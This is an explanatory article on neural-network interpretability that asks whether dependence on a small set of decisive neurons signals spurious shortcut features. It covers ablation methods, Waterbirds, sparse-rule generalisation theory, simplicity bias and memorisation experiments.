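# Does reliance on very few neurons mean a model has learned spurious features?

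## What it means for a model to depend on a few neurons

A neural network depends on a few neurons for a task when switching them off changes its output on that task far more than switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons. These neurons are the decisive units for the task. Researchers often find them in both image classifiers and language models. Their presence may mean that training produced a compact and correct way of doing the task, or that the network relies on a spurious feature, which is a property that goes with the right answer in the training data but does not make it right. A network that relies on a spurious feature can pass its tests and then fail on data where that feature no longer goes with the right answer.

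### Units, activations and ablation

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The first list encodes the input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and the last contains a score for each possible answer. Every number in between is the activation of one neuron on that input. Convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images, apply each small detector at every position in the picture, and the results from one detector form a channel. A "unit" can be either a neuron or a channel.

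To learn whether a unit matters, researchers ablate it: they fix its activation at some value, run the network again and compare the outputs. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, mean ablation sets it to the unit's average over a collection of inputs, and resampling sets it to the unit's value on another input. The choice matters because, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, mean ablation and resampling delete only the information that varies across the inputs, while zero ablation also deletes what stays constant.

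The two methods can therefore give opposite results for the same neurons. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports an example from a small language model that had to pick a country's capital from two options. Zeroing twelve selected neurons cut the model's margin (the score of the right option minus the score of the wrong one) by 27%, while zeroing twelve random neurons had almost no effect. But setting the selected neurons to their average values from other capital questions also had almost no effect. Their activations varied little between questions, with a typical deviation of 0.12 against a typical size of 2.53. The model needed that steady signal, but there was no sign that the neurons held information about a particular capital, such as Paris.

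A claim that a model "needs" certain neurons is incomplete without a description of what replaced their activations. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports that in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, zeroing channels did much less damage than setting them to their mean. One likely reason is that many units in such networks are at or near zero on most inputs. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, accepts zero ablation only for units whose default value is zero.

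### Necessary sets and sufficient sets

A set of units is necessary for a behaviour if removing it changes the output. Since removing any units at all may do some harm, the comparison with random units belongs in the definition. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measure necessity as

necessity = (accuracy without a random set − accuracy without the chosen set) ÷ accuracy of the intact model,

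where the random set has the same size and the same mix of component types as the chosen one. If a model gets 90% of questions right, 85% after losing the random set and 40% after losing the chosen set, the necessity is 0.5. A set is sufficient if keeping it, while removing the other units in the same layers, preserves the output. Researchers often call a set of units that carries out one behaviour, together with the connections between them, a circuit.

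A group of six neurons in the language model Llama-3.1-8B passes both tests. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that these neurons, one in each of six layers, promote words that start with a vowel after the article "an". The model's first choice to continue "Diagnostic services play an" is "essential", but without the group it becomes "crucial". Over thousands of texts that end in "an", the researchers measured the change in the model's next-word probabilities using the KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. Zeroing the six neurons gave a median of 4.99, while zeroing six random ones left most predictions nearly unchanged. When they instead kept the six, plus four neurons that matter for a great many texts, and zeroed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, the median was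 0.053. This shows sufficiency only within those six layers, because all the other layers kept running.

Yet no single one of the six is necessary, not even the strongest, which produces most of the group's effect when it is the only one left. With the rest of those layers already switched off, Shilov and colleagues removed the six neurons in every combination. Removing any one of them left the divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, about the same as with all six in place. Removing a certain pair raised it to 0.65, removing a third neuron as well raised it to 2.20, and removing all six raised it to 4.56.

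This is redundancy, where several units do the same job, so losing one changes little. Mueller borrows an example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, and it shatters. It would still have shattered if either one had not thrown, so a test that removes one throw at a time finds that neither rock broke the bottle. Ablating one neuron at a time can miss the effect of redundant neurons in the same way. In 2024 Mueller could point to no confirmed case in a large language model where several units were each sufficient at the same time, and thought that effects would more often add up. The "an" group comes close, though its members are unequal and only partly replace one another. Not every group is redundant. In a group that copies names from earlier in a text, losing one particular neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

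Neither test rules out that another set of neurons could produce the behaviour equally well. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against the common inference from "changing these components changes the behaviour" to "these components are the mechanism".

### Core and spurious features: the Waterbirds data

Ablation shows which units matter, but not which features they respond to. The usual teaching example for features is Waterbirds, a set of doctored bird photographs. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of their original pictures and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to predict whether the bird is a waterbird or a landbird. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. The shape of the bird is a core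 feature because it determines the label. The background is a spurious feature, or shortcut, because it usually agrees with the label but does not affect what kind of bird is in the picture.

The 4,795 training images fall into four groups by bird type and background: 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022, *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*). The last two are the minority groups, in which the background shortcut gives the wrong label. A classifier that used only the background would get 4,555 images (95%) right and the other 240 wrong.

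Average accuracy hides this kind of failure, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of label and spurious feature that the model handles worst. For the background-only classifier, it is zero. Sagawa and colleagues trained a real network in the standard way, and its average test accuracy was 97.3% while its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The average weights each group by its share of the training data, so the minority groups hardly affect it. If waterbirds on land are more common in use than they were in training, the average doesn't indicate how accurate the model will be. Such a change in how often features occur or appear together is called a distribution shift.

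The same network classified every training image correctly, including the 240 exceptions. At least part of this was memorisation, meaning that the network got individual training examples right without a rule that carries over to new ones. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, describe this combination of relying on the background and memorising exceptions as typical. A model that relies on the background fits most of the data and has only a few remaining examples to ignore or memorise. A model that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues found that networks misled by backgrounds still classified birds well when the background was plain grey, so the networks had learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight.

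### Three readings of a small decisive set

A small set of decisive units in a classifier could be a compact and correct solution. There are fewer short rules than long ones, so a short rule that fits a lot of data is less likely to fit by luck. A rule that uses few properties of the input also has fewer ways to break when the data change. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) turns this idea into a formal account of when learning carries over to new conditions.

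The few neurons could also encode a shortcut, since shortcuts can be simple too. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish how reliably a feature indicates the label from how easily a network can extract it. In their experiments, networks relied on the easier feature even when it was less reliable. One image classifier, for example, used the larger object in the picture, although a smaller object predicted the label better. Backgrounds are large and a patch of solid colour is simple to detect, so a shortcut might need only a few neurons. Both arguments are plausible, but which one applies depends on whether the simplest feature in the data is also the one that makes the label correct, and counting neurons cannot determine that.

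The set may also reflect no rule for the task at all. Some neurons may mainly fit memorised cases, like the exceptions in Waterbirds, and not help classify new birds. The selection method may also have chosen more or less arbitrarily among interchangeable neurons. Li and Subramani used two methods to rank neurons on the same models and tasks, and only 16% of the neurons chosen by either method were chosen by both. Yavuz found 28 cases where overwriting a group of up to twelve neurons switched the model's preferred answer. In 17 of them, the group contained two subsets with no neuron in common, and overwriting either one was enough to switch the answer.

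Some neurons are necessary for nearly every input. Shilov and colleagues set aside 17 "always on" neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked among the most influential in their layers on more than a fifth of all texts. Removing such a neuron would hurt performance on bird names, but also on much else.

### How many units, and what they respond to

How many neurons a decision depends on is a separate question from what those neurons respond to, and all or nearly all combinations of answers occur.

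| | Core feature | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| **Few units** | Six neurons favour vowel-initial words after "an" | Some units in a skin-lesion classifier respond almost only to a colour patch |
| **Many units** | A language model recalls a fact through many neurons that represent related concepts | Vision transformers rely on the same colour patch, with no clear set of units for it |

Both skin-lesion examples come from Le and colleagues. In their training data, coloured calibration patches appear in nearly half of the images of benign lesions and in none of the malignant ones. A convolutional network trained on these images had some units in its last layer that focused on the patch and little else. This is an imperfect example of a shortcut held in a few units, because cutting those units off raised accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch by only three points, from 37% to 40%. Other units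 must have carried much of the shortcut. In vision transformers, a newer design for images, a clear set of patch units was harder to find, but that did not mean the models were safe from the shortcut. The two transformers scored 16% and 12% on those lesions, worse than any of the three convolutional networks, which scored between 22% and 42%.

The example of recalled facts comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which found that making a language model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

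Whether a number of neurons counts as "few" also depends on what it is compared with. Six neurons out of 86,016 are a tiny share, but they serve one narrow behaviour. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep at each word or word fragment for its predictions in general to stay almost as good. The share fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number of neurons rose about twentyfold.

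A unit may also respond to more than one kind of thing. A well-known neuron in an early image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, and Anthropic (2023) treated such mixtures as common enough to make neurons a poor unit for human understanding. Cammarata disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimating that about 90% of neurons in one recent language model have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately. The disagreement comes partly from whether one measures what triggers a neuron or what it adds to the output. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that promotes the name "John" both when the text is a question about who wrote the last of the four Gospels and when it is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. The triggers look unrelated, but the neuron's contribution is the same. Shone and Dunlap found that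 a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Mixed units still complicate the study of shortcuts. Some units in the skin-lesion classifier focused on the lesion in one image and on the patch in another, so they belong in neither column of the table.

To find out what units respond to, researchers often train a sparse probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property, such as whether a text is in French, from the activations of only a few of a model's units. If the probe does well on new inputs, those units carry information about the property. But the model may never use that information, and when several units carry the same information, which ones end up in the probe can be close to arbitrary. Ablation can show that the model uses a unit without showing what the unit is used for.

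## What theory predicts about rules that use few features

Most of the relevant theory is about the input features a rule depends on rather than about neurons. Some of it gives conditions under which a rule that uses few features generalizes to new data. Other theory predicts which rule training will find when several fit the training data, and that rule is often the shortcut.

### A guarantee for sparse rules

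Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs, and the top-left pixel happens to be red in every training photograph. A rule that always labels the animal correctly fits the data, but so does a rule that labels it correctly when the pixel is red and incorrectly otherwise. Aaronson and colleagues use this example to show that a good fit cannot by itself explain why learning carries over to new conditions. They argue that the first rule is better because it depends on fewer features.

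Their theorem describes each input as a list of n features and calls a rule k-sparse if its answer depends on at most k of them. It assumes that the true rule is k-sparse. Let ε be the error rate one is willing to accept and δ the accepted chance of drawing a misleading sample. The number of training examples m must then satisfy

m ≥ C × (V + k log n) ÷ ε × log(1 ÷ (δε)),

where C is a constant and V is the VC dimension of the rules on k features. The VC dimension is a standard measure of flexibility: the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. With a sample of this size, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every k-sparse rule that fits all the training examples has an error rate of at most ε on the test data, provided that the test data meet one condition.

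The term k log n comes from not knowing in advance which features matter. With 1,000 features, it is about 69 for a rule that uses ten of them and about 6,900 for a rule that uses them all. V usually grows with k too.

The condition applies to the combined set of features used by the learned rule and the true rule. Every combination of these features' values must be as common in the test data as in the training data, while all other features may change in any way. This is enough because whether the learned rule is right on an input depends only on the features in the combined set, so errors are also equally common in the training and test data. The usual theory of learning without a distribution shift then gives the sample size needed.

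A learned rule can fail on test data even if the true rule's features behave just as they did in training. Suppose the correct label is x1, and x2 is 0 throughout training. The rule "answer x1, but flip the answer when x2 is 1" fits the training data perfectly and uses only two features. If x2 is always 1 in the test data, this rule is always wrong, even though x1 behaves exactly as before. Sparsity therefore helps in a second way, because only the features used by the true and learned rules, at most 2k in total, have to stay the same.

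### When two sparse rules fit equally well

A version of the Waterbirds problem shows a limit of this guarantee. Let x1 be the bird's shape, which determines the label, and x2 the background. In training, x2 always equals x1, so the rules "use x1" and "use x2" both fit the data perfectly. The two rules are also equally sparse.

The guarantee for "use x1" holds whatever happens to the backgrounds, because the combined set of features contains only x1. For "use x2", the set contains both features, so the guarantee holds only if bird and background stay together. If they disagree half the time in the test data, "use x2" has no useful guarantee and is right only half the time. Someone who doesn't know the true rule cannot tell which guarantee applies to the rule they have learned.

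A few exceptions in the training data change this. Aaronson and colleagues extend the theorem to training and test data that overlap without matching, using a quantity called the weight ratio, r. This is the smallest ratio of an event's training probability to its test probability, among events that involve the relevant features and have a test probability of at least ε. If bird and background disagree in 5% of training cases and 50% of test cases, r is 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.1. With no exceptions in training, r would be zero.

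In the sample bound, rε replaces ε, so the required sample grows slightly more than tenfold because of the logarithm. In return, the rule "use x2" no longer fits the training data, since it gets 5% of the examples wrong. Even a random sample of 100 examples has only a 0.6% chance of containing no exceptions.

The real Waterbirds data have the same 5% of exceptions, yet the network that fitted them all in training still did badly on such images at test time. The theorem does not rule this out because it covers only sparse rules, and memorising individual photographs requires a rule that uses many details of the image.

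Errors in the labels weaken the guarantee further. When no sparse rule fits perfectly, the bound on the test error becomes

(lowest training error + lowest combined error) ÷ r + ε,

where the combined error is the sum of one rule's training and test errors. If the best rule gets 1% of cases wrong in both training and testing, and r is 0.1, the bound is (0.01 + 0.02) ÷ 0.1, or 30%, plus ε. The required sample now grows with 1 ÷ r², which makes it a hundred times larger instead of ten.

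### An experiment with census data

Aaronson and colleagues illustrate the link between sparsity and distribution shift with 2024 US census data on 81,451 people in California and 58,797 in Texas. They trained a simple linear classifier (logistic regression) on 80% of the Californians to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then tested it on the remaining Californians and all the Texans. The data had 711 columns, most of them yes-or-no entries for categories such as occupation. Only 287 of the columns came from features that the benchmark's designers had chosen for predicting income. The researchers controlled how many columns the classifier used by varying a penalty on the size of its coefficients, which set many of them to zero. The accuracies below give equal weight to the two income classes.

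| Columns used (average) | Accuracy on other Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

The classifiers with 102 and 702 columns scored almost the same in tests within California, but more than nine points apart in Texas. The sparsest classifier, though, with only eight columns, scored five points lower than the 102-column one in both states. A moderate number of features worked best, and performance changed little over a broad range around it.

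Around the point where accuracy in Texas began to fall, the classifiers began to use columns whose frequencies differed more between the two states. This fits the theory but does not test it, because the researchers compared columns one at a time and don't know which features the true rule uses. Logistic regression has no hidden neurons, so the experiment concerns only sparse inputs.

### Why training often finds the shortcut

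The theorem covers every sparse rule that fits, but it does not provide a way to find one. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that most reduces the error on the training data. Networks trained this way tend to learn simple rules, which is called simplicity bias. Researchers long saw this bias mainly as an explanation of why networks work well on new data.

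Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, showed that a preference for simple features can reduce accuracy. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces that a boundary between the classes needs. One cut is enough if one class has low values of the feature and the other has high values, but it takes four if the classes alternate in five bands. When simple and complex features all predicted the label perfectly, networks used only the simplest one, and scrambling all the others did not affect their answers. This happened even with one simple feature and 249 complex ones. It also happened when the simple feature was right only 95% of the time and every complex one was always right. The networks then reached a test accuracy of about 95%, although they could reach 100% when the researchers removed the simple feature.

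These data were artificial, but the same paper also has a version with images. Each image joined a handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 to a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digits, though one of them could distinguish cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyzes this process mathematically from start to finish in a network with one hidden layer. The inputs are lists of n values, each +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two values, which is +1 if they differ and −1 if they are the same. The third value is a shortcut that equals the label in all but a small minority of examples.

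Neither of the first two values is informative about the label on its own, but the third is, so the weights on the shortcut receive a consistent push from the start of training. The weights that could compute XOR grow at a similar rate, but their initial push is smaller by a factor of about √n. Once the network is confidently right on the majority of examples, those examples hardly contribute to further updates, and the network almost stops learning XOR. By the end, accuracy is close to 100% on the majority and close to zero on the minority. Without the shortcut, the same amount of data would have been enough to learn XOR.

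This result complicates the guarantee for sparse rules. XOR uses only two features, so if the minority is not too rare, the number of examples needed to rule out the shortcut grows only as a power of log n. The network in the proof is trained on more than n examples and still predicts from the shortcut. The data are enough to identify the right rule, but gradient descent doesn't find it in the time allowed.

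The proof requires the minority's share to shrink faster than 1/log n as n, the number of inputs, grows. When LaBonte and Muthukumar ran simulations with a fixed and large enough share, some neurons eventually learned XOR while others kept the shortcut. Their proof that XOR overtakes the shortcut covers only an idealised case with a single neuron.

*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) separately tests how a shortcut's complexity and reliability affect how much it delays learning of the true rule. In one set of experiments, the true rule was the product of ten values of +1 or −1, and the shortcut was the product of four others. Simpler shortcuts delayed learning for longer, and even shortcuts almost as complex as the true rule caused some delay. Reliability made little difference up to a threshold, beyond which the delay rose sharply. But with unlimited fresh data, the network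 eventually learned the true rule perfectly, even when the shortcut agreed with the label 99% of the time.

A calculation in the same paper explains the delay. Once part of the network has learned the shortcut as well as it can, the push towards the true rule is multiplied by 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of examples in which the shortcut is right. This is 0.19 when p is 95% and 0.04 when p is 99%. The calculation assumes that the rest of the network has not yet learned anything. In the experiments, separate groups of neurons learned the shortcut and the true rule, and the shortcut neurons remained after the network had mastered the true rule. Finding a group of shortcut neurons therefore does not show that the network has failed to learn the true rule.

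In both the XOR problem and the products of four and ten values, the shortcut uses fewer features than the true rule. A preference for sparse rules would therefore lead a model to learn the shortcut unless the exceptions in the data ruled it out.

### Reliability, ease and the amount of data

Simplicity is only one reason a network may favour a feature. Another is availability, which Hermann and colleagues define as how easily a network can extract the feature. They varied availability by scaling a feature up, or by passing it through extra nonlinear steps that the network had to undo.

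They also analysed very wide networks with one hidden layer. If the hidden layer is linear, the network has no bias towards the more available feature. If it uses ReLU, a common function that turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, the network relies more on the feature with the larger value of

a × μ,

where a is the feature's scale and μ measures how far apart the feature puts the two classes. By this formula, a feature that is right 75% of the time outweighs one that is right 90% of the time once its scale is about twice as large. The analysis approximates the ReLU network with a simpler function and assumes that the values in each class vary little, so it is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

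Networks showed the same bias on Waterbirds images, relying on the background more than a statistically optimal classifier would, given how often the background predicted the bird type correctly. They classified birds on mismatched backgrounds more accurately when the researchers enlarged the birds, removed patches of the background or removed its colour.

*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that, on images whose texture determines their class, networks learned from a few low-frequency components, which are broad, gradual changes in brightness. The many high-frequency components, which carry fine detail, predicted the class better.

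Simplicity can also protect a network from a shortcut. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. The length of the description is

L + N × D,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of examples, and D is the number of extra bits per example needed to correct the rule's imperfect predictions. A simple shortcut has a small L but a larger D, so it wins when data are scarce. If the true rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.2 bits per example, it becomes the better choice after 5,000 examples.

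The researchers tested this by training networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5, with the digit's colour as a simple shortcut. With more data, networks switched from colour to shape, as predicted. In a second version, the images carried watermarks that predicted the label better than the shape did, but only for a network that had learned many separate patterns. Networks with a moderate amount of data used the shape, and networks with more data switched to the watermarks. Across all versions, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The researchers estimated L from how quickly networks learned each feature, so the predictions aren't based on the features alone.

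Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) argue in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that computing each update from the whole dataset favours the shortcut, while small random batches favour the core feature. They assume that each feature already has its own group of neurons. In their experiments with coloured digits, smaller batches also reduced the bias towards the shortcut. The XOR proof uses random batches too, but each must contain more than n examples, so the two results do not directly conflict.

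### Few features can mean many neurons

A rule that uses few features of the input need not use few neurons. In the XOR problem, the shortcut is a single input value, but by the end of the first phase of training, every hidden neuron responds mainly to it. Shah and colleagues prove something similar for their simplest feature, which has the largest weight in every hidden neuron. The correct XOR rule, on the other hand, needs only four neurons:

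label = ½ × (|x1 − x2| − |x1 + x2|),

where computing each absolute value takes two ReLU neurons. Ablation would find a small decisive set in this minimal correct network. It would find none in a wide network that relied on the shortcut alone, because the shortcut would be spread over all its neurons.

A single neuron can also depend on many inputs. For example, a neuron that computes the average brightness of a 224-by-224-pixel picture depends on all 50,176 pixels.

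The number of neurons also depends on how the network represents its information. Write a layer's activations as a list h, and let the next layer compute W × h, where W is a table of weights. Now rotate the activations with a matrix R, and multiply the weights by the inverse of R to compensate. The next layer computes

(W × R⁻¹) × (R × h) = W × h,

so the output is exactly the same. But suppose that one neuron out of four carried a signal of size s, and the next layer read it with a weight of 1. A suitable rotation gives each of the four an activation of s ÷ 2 and a weight of ½. Before the rotation, zeroing the first neuron removed the whole signal. Afterwards, zeroing any one of them removes only a quarter of it.

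ReLU limits this freedom because it acts on each neuron separately, so rotating its inputs would generally change the output. Individual neurons may therefore be a natural unit, and there is some evidence for this in language models. But even with ReLU, the number of neurons a model relies on can change while the function stays the same. For example, one can replace a neuron with ten copies, each with a tenth of its outgoing weight, and no single copy will matter much.

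To avoid this dependence, Aaronson and colleagues count directions instead of individual features. Their "subspace juntas" are rules of the form

answer = g(W × x),

where x is the list of n inputs, W turns it into only k numbers, and g computes the answer from those. Each of the k numbers may be a mixture of all the inputs. The average-brightness rule has k = 1, since it needs one number, however many pixels go into it. Rotating the inputs changes W but leaves k the same.

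A similar guarantee holds for these rules. Training and test data must agree on all the directions that the learned rule and the true rule use, but may differ in every other direction. This guarantee requires a larger sample, because specifying ten directions in a space of 1,000 features takes 10 × 1,000 numbers, and the new bound contains a term of that size. Choosing ten of the 1,000 features added only about 69 to the earlier bound. The new bound applies to a broad family of rules that includes ReLU networks, but no finite sample is enough if g can be any function.

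Theory gives some reason to expect trained networks to have this form. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, rigorously defined simplicity bias and established it for networks with one hidden layer. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) summarises their result as a tendency to depend on only a low-dimensional projection of the input, which is the same idea as a small k. But a rule with a small k can still be wrong, as with the XOR shortcut, which uses one direction when the true rule needs two.

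### Assumptions that trained networks may not meet

The guarantee for sparse rules counts every feature that can affect the answer, however slightly. An image classifier probably responds a little to almost every pixel, so it is not sparse in this sense even if a few pixels largely determine its answer. The theorem has no version for rules that are only approximately sparse.

The theorem also takes the list of features as given. The shape of a bird is one feature to a person, but in an image it is a pattern across thousands of pixels. If we treat the neurons of a late layer as the features, a classifier that reads only six of them is 6-sparse. But training shaped those neurons using the same examples that the classifier must fit, and the theorem requires features that are fixed before the sample is drawn. Fitting the classifier to a fresh sample would solve this problem, but the activations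 of the relevant neurons would still need to have the same distribution in training and testing. Neurons that respond to backgrounds fail this condition when the backgrounds change.

Fully checking the condition also requires knowing which features the true rule uses. Aaronson and colleagues leave open how to find the relevant directions efficiently. The XOR result shows that gradient descent can miss a sparse rule even when there is enough data to identify it.

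Finally, ablation may miss units that the learned rule depends on. Suppose one neuron detects x2 in a network that learned the earlier rule, which flips its answer when x2 is 1. In training, x2 is always 0, so the neuron's activation never changes. Replacing that activation with its average over the training data has no effect, so the neuron does not appear among the decisive units, even though it determines every answer when x2 is 1.

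## Experiments in which networks memorise labels or rare examples

Researchers can force a network to memorise by shuffling the labels of its training photographs, so that a picture of a frog may be labelled "truck". The network can then fit the data only by learning the pictures one by one. Researchers can compare it with a network trained on the true labels to see how memorisation changes the way a network depends on its units.

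### Networks trained on shuffled labels

The idea that dependence on single units is linked to poor generalisation comes largely from *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, by Ari Morcos and three colleagues at DeepMind. They trained networks on three image collections, shuffling a different fraction of the labels each time. They then set more and more units to zero in random order and measured accuracy on the training images, since no network can predict a shuffled label for a new image. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on true labels, although shuffling a larger fraction did not always make accuracy fall faster. Adding random noise to all the units gave a similar result.

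A network can fit shuffled labels only by memorising them, so Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks on the unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs. These networks differed only in their starting weights, data order and learning rate. The five that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst.

In another test, the researchers varied the training settings across 192 models. They measured each model's robustness by the area under its ablation curve, which plots accuracy against the share of units removed. The rank correlation between this area and test accuracy was 0.914, where 1 would mean that both rank the models identically.

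These experiments are good evidence that networks that are easily disrupted by random ablation also tend to do worse on new images. But the new images came from the same source as the training images, so a network that relied on a shortcut could still score well on them. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about spurious features.

### What random ablation measures

Morcos and colleagues expected a memorising network to use more of its units, because memorising many unrelated labels takes more information than learning a rule. A unit picked at random is then more likely to be one that the network needs. This reasoning is close to the opposite of the idea that bad networks rely on very few units, although the results are easy to read that way, especially when the networks are described as "more reliant on single directions".

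A calculation shows the difference. Take two networks with 1,000 units each, and suppose that each fails as soon as it loses any unit it needs. The first needs five units and the second needs 500. If we remove 100 units at random, the probability that the first network keeps all five is

(900 × 899 × 898 × 897 × 896) ÷ (1000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) ≈ 0.59.

The second network loses about 50 of the units it needs, and its chance of keeping all 500 is less than one in 10³⁰. If a share f of all units is removed, a network that needs k of them still works with a probability of about (1 − f)ᵏ. The area under this curve is 1 ÷ (k + 1), which is 0.17 for five units and 0.002 for 500. By this measure, the network with five decisive units is more robust.

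Real networks usually get worse gradually. If accuracy fell in proportion to the share of needed units lost, both networks would lose 10% of those units on average, and their average curves would be the same. In neither case does needing fewer units make the area under the curve smaller. A small area suggests that a network depends on many units and has little redundancy. Concentration would cause large differences between removal orders, because the first network would still work in some and fail in others.

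Redundancy can also hide dependence on a few units, up to a point. Morcos and colleagues trained some networks with dropout, which switches off a random share of the units at each training step. Networks that memorised shuffled labels withstood ablation of up to about the same share of units, then deteriorated much faster than networks trained on true labels. The researchers had predicted this because a network can survive dropout by making just enough copies of what it has memorised.

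### Units that matter for particular classes

A unit can matter a great deal for a few kinds of input but have little effect on average accuracy. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 types of place. Removing one channel that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy on new images only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. For more than half of the channels in the same layer, removing the channel lowered accuracy on at least one class by over ten points.

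In the same study, Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed the channel whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. The first ten removals lowered that accuracy by more than 40 points on average, while removing random channels made almost no difference. A network can therefore depend on a few units for a class and still recognise new examples of it. This doesn't show that those units encode a core feature. They might detect beds, for example, which are a good clue to a youth hostel but don't appear in a photo of the building from the street.

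Researchers have also asked whether the important units are those that respond mainly to one class. They measure this with class selectivity:

selectivity = (a − b) ÷ (a + b),

where a is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and b is its average for all other classes. The value is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. Morcos and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.095) between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it in a small network for handwritten digits. In the CIFAR-10 networks the correlation was negative (−0.428), mainly because of the early layers.

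Zhou and colleagues also found that a unit's selectivity poorly predicted how much overall accuracy fell when the unit was removed, but was a good predictor of the largest drop in any one class. These findings are compatible because, with 365 equally common classes, removing a unit could take one class from perfect accuracy to zero and lower overall accuracy by only 0.27 percentage points.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether networks need to learn selective units, which removing units from a trained network cannot show. They added a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised selectivity. Penalising it raised one network's test accuracy by over 2%. In another, it cut average selectivity about twentyfold and lowered accuracy by only about 2%. Rewarding selectivity made every network worse. Leavitt and Morcos also checked that the penalty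 had not simply moved the selectivity from single units to combinations of units.

However, selectivity doesn't distinguish core features from shortcuts. In the Waterbirds training set, a unit that was active only on pictures with water would respond to 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds. Its selectivity would be (0.95 − 0.05) ÷ (0.95 + 0.05) = 0.90, close to the score of 1 for a perfect waterbird detector. Selectivity also doesn't indicate how many units the network needs, since the network could have one selective unit for each class or a hundred.

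### Where a network keeps a memorised example

A network that memorises may need many units overall but only a few for each memorised example. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* by giving 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images a random wrong label. After training, for each of 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled images, they searched for the channel that mattered most to that image and least to the others, zeroed it, and repeated this until the prediction changed.

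Changing the network's prediction required removing an average of 5.1 channels for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. Accuracy on the rest of the training set was also about 10% higher after the removals for mislabelled images than after those for correctly labelled ones. The removed channels were spread over many layers. These findings are consistent with the results for shuffled labels, because if thousands of memorised images each depend on a different handful of channels, the whole network would depend on many.

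But even when a few neurons are necessary for an example, the network may also store information about it elsewhere. In another experiment, Maini and colleagues reset one layer at a time and retrained it using only correctly labelled images. For most layers, the network again gave the mislabelled images their wrong labels, even though the retraining had not included those images. The other layers already held enough information to reproduce the labels. The same happened with unusual but correctly labelled images, which resemble the minority groups in Waterbirds more than mislabelled images do.

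Training can direct memorisation into chosen units. Maini and colleagues reserved part of each layer and assigned each training image a few units there that were active only for that image. Switching off the reserved units after training reduced accuracy on mislabelled CIFAR-10 images from 99.3% to 3.1%, while test accuracy rose from 79.3% to 82.7%. Making the network sparse did not have this effect, as a network with only 40% of its weights still fitted 99.8% of the mislabelled images.

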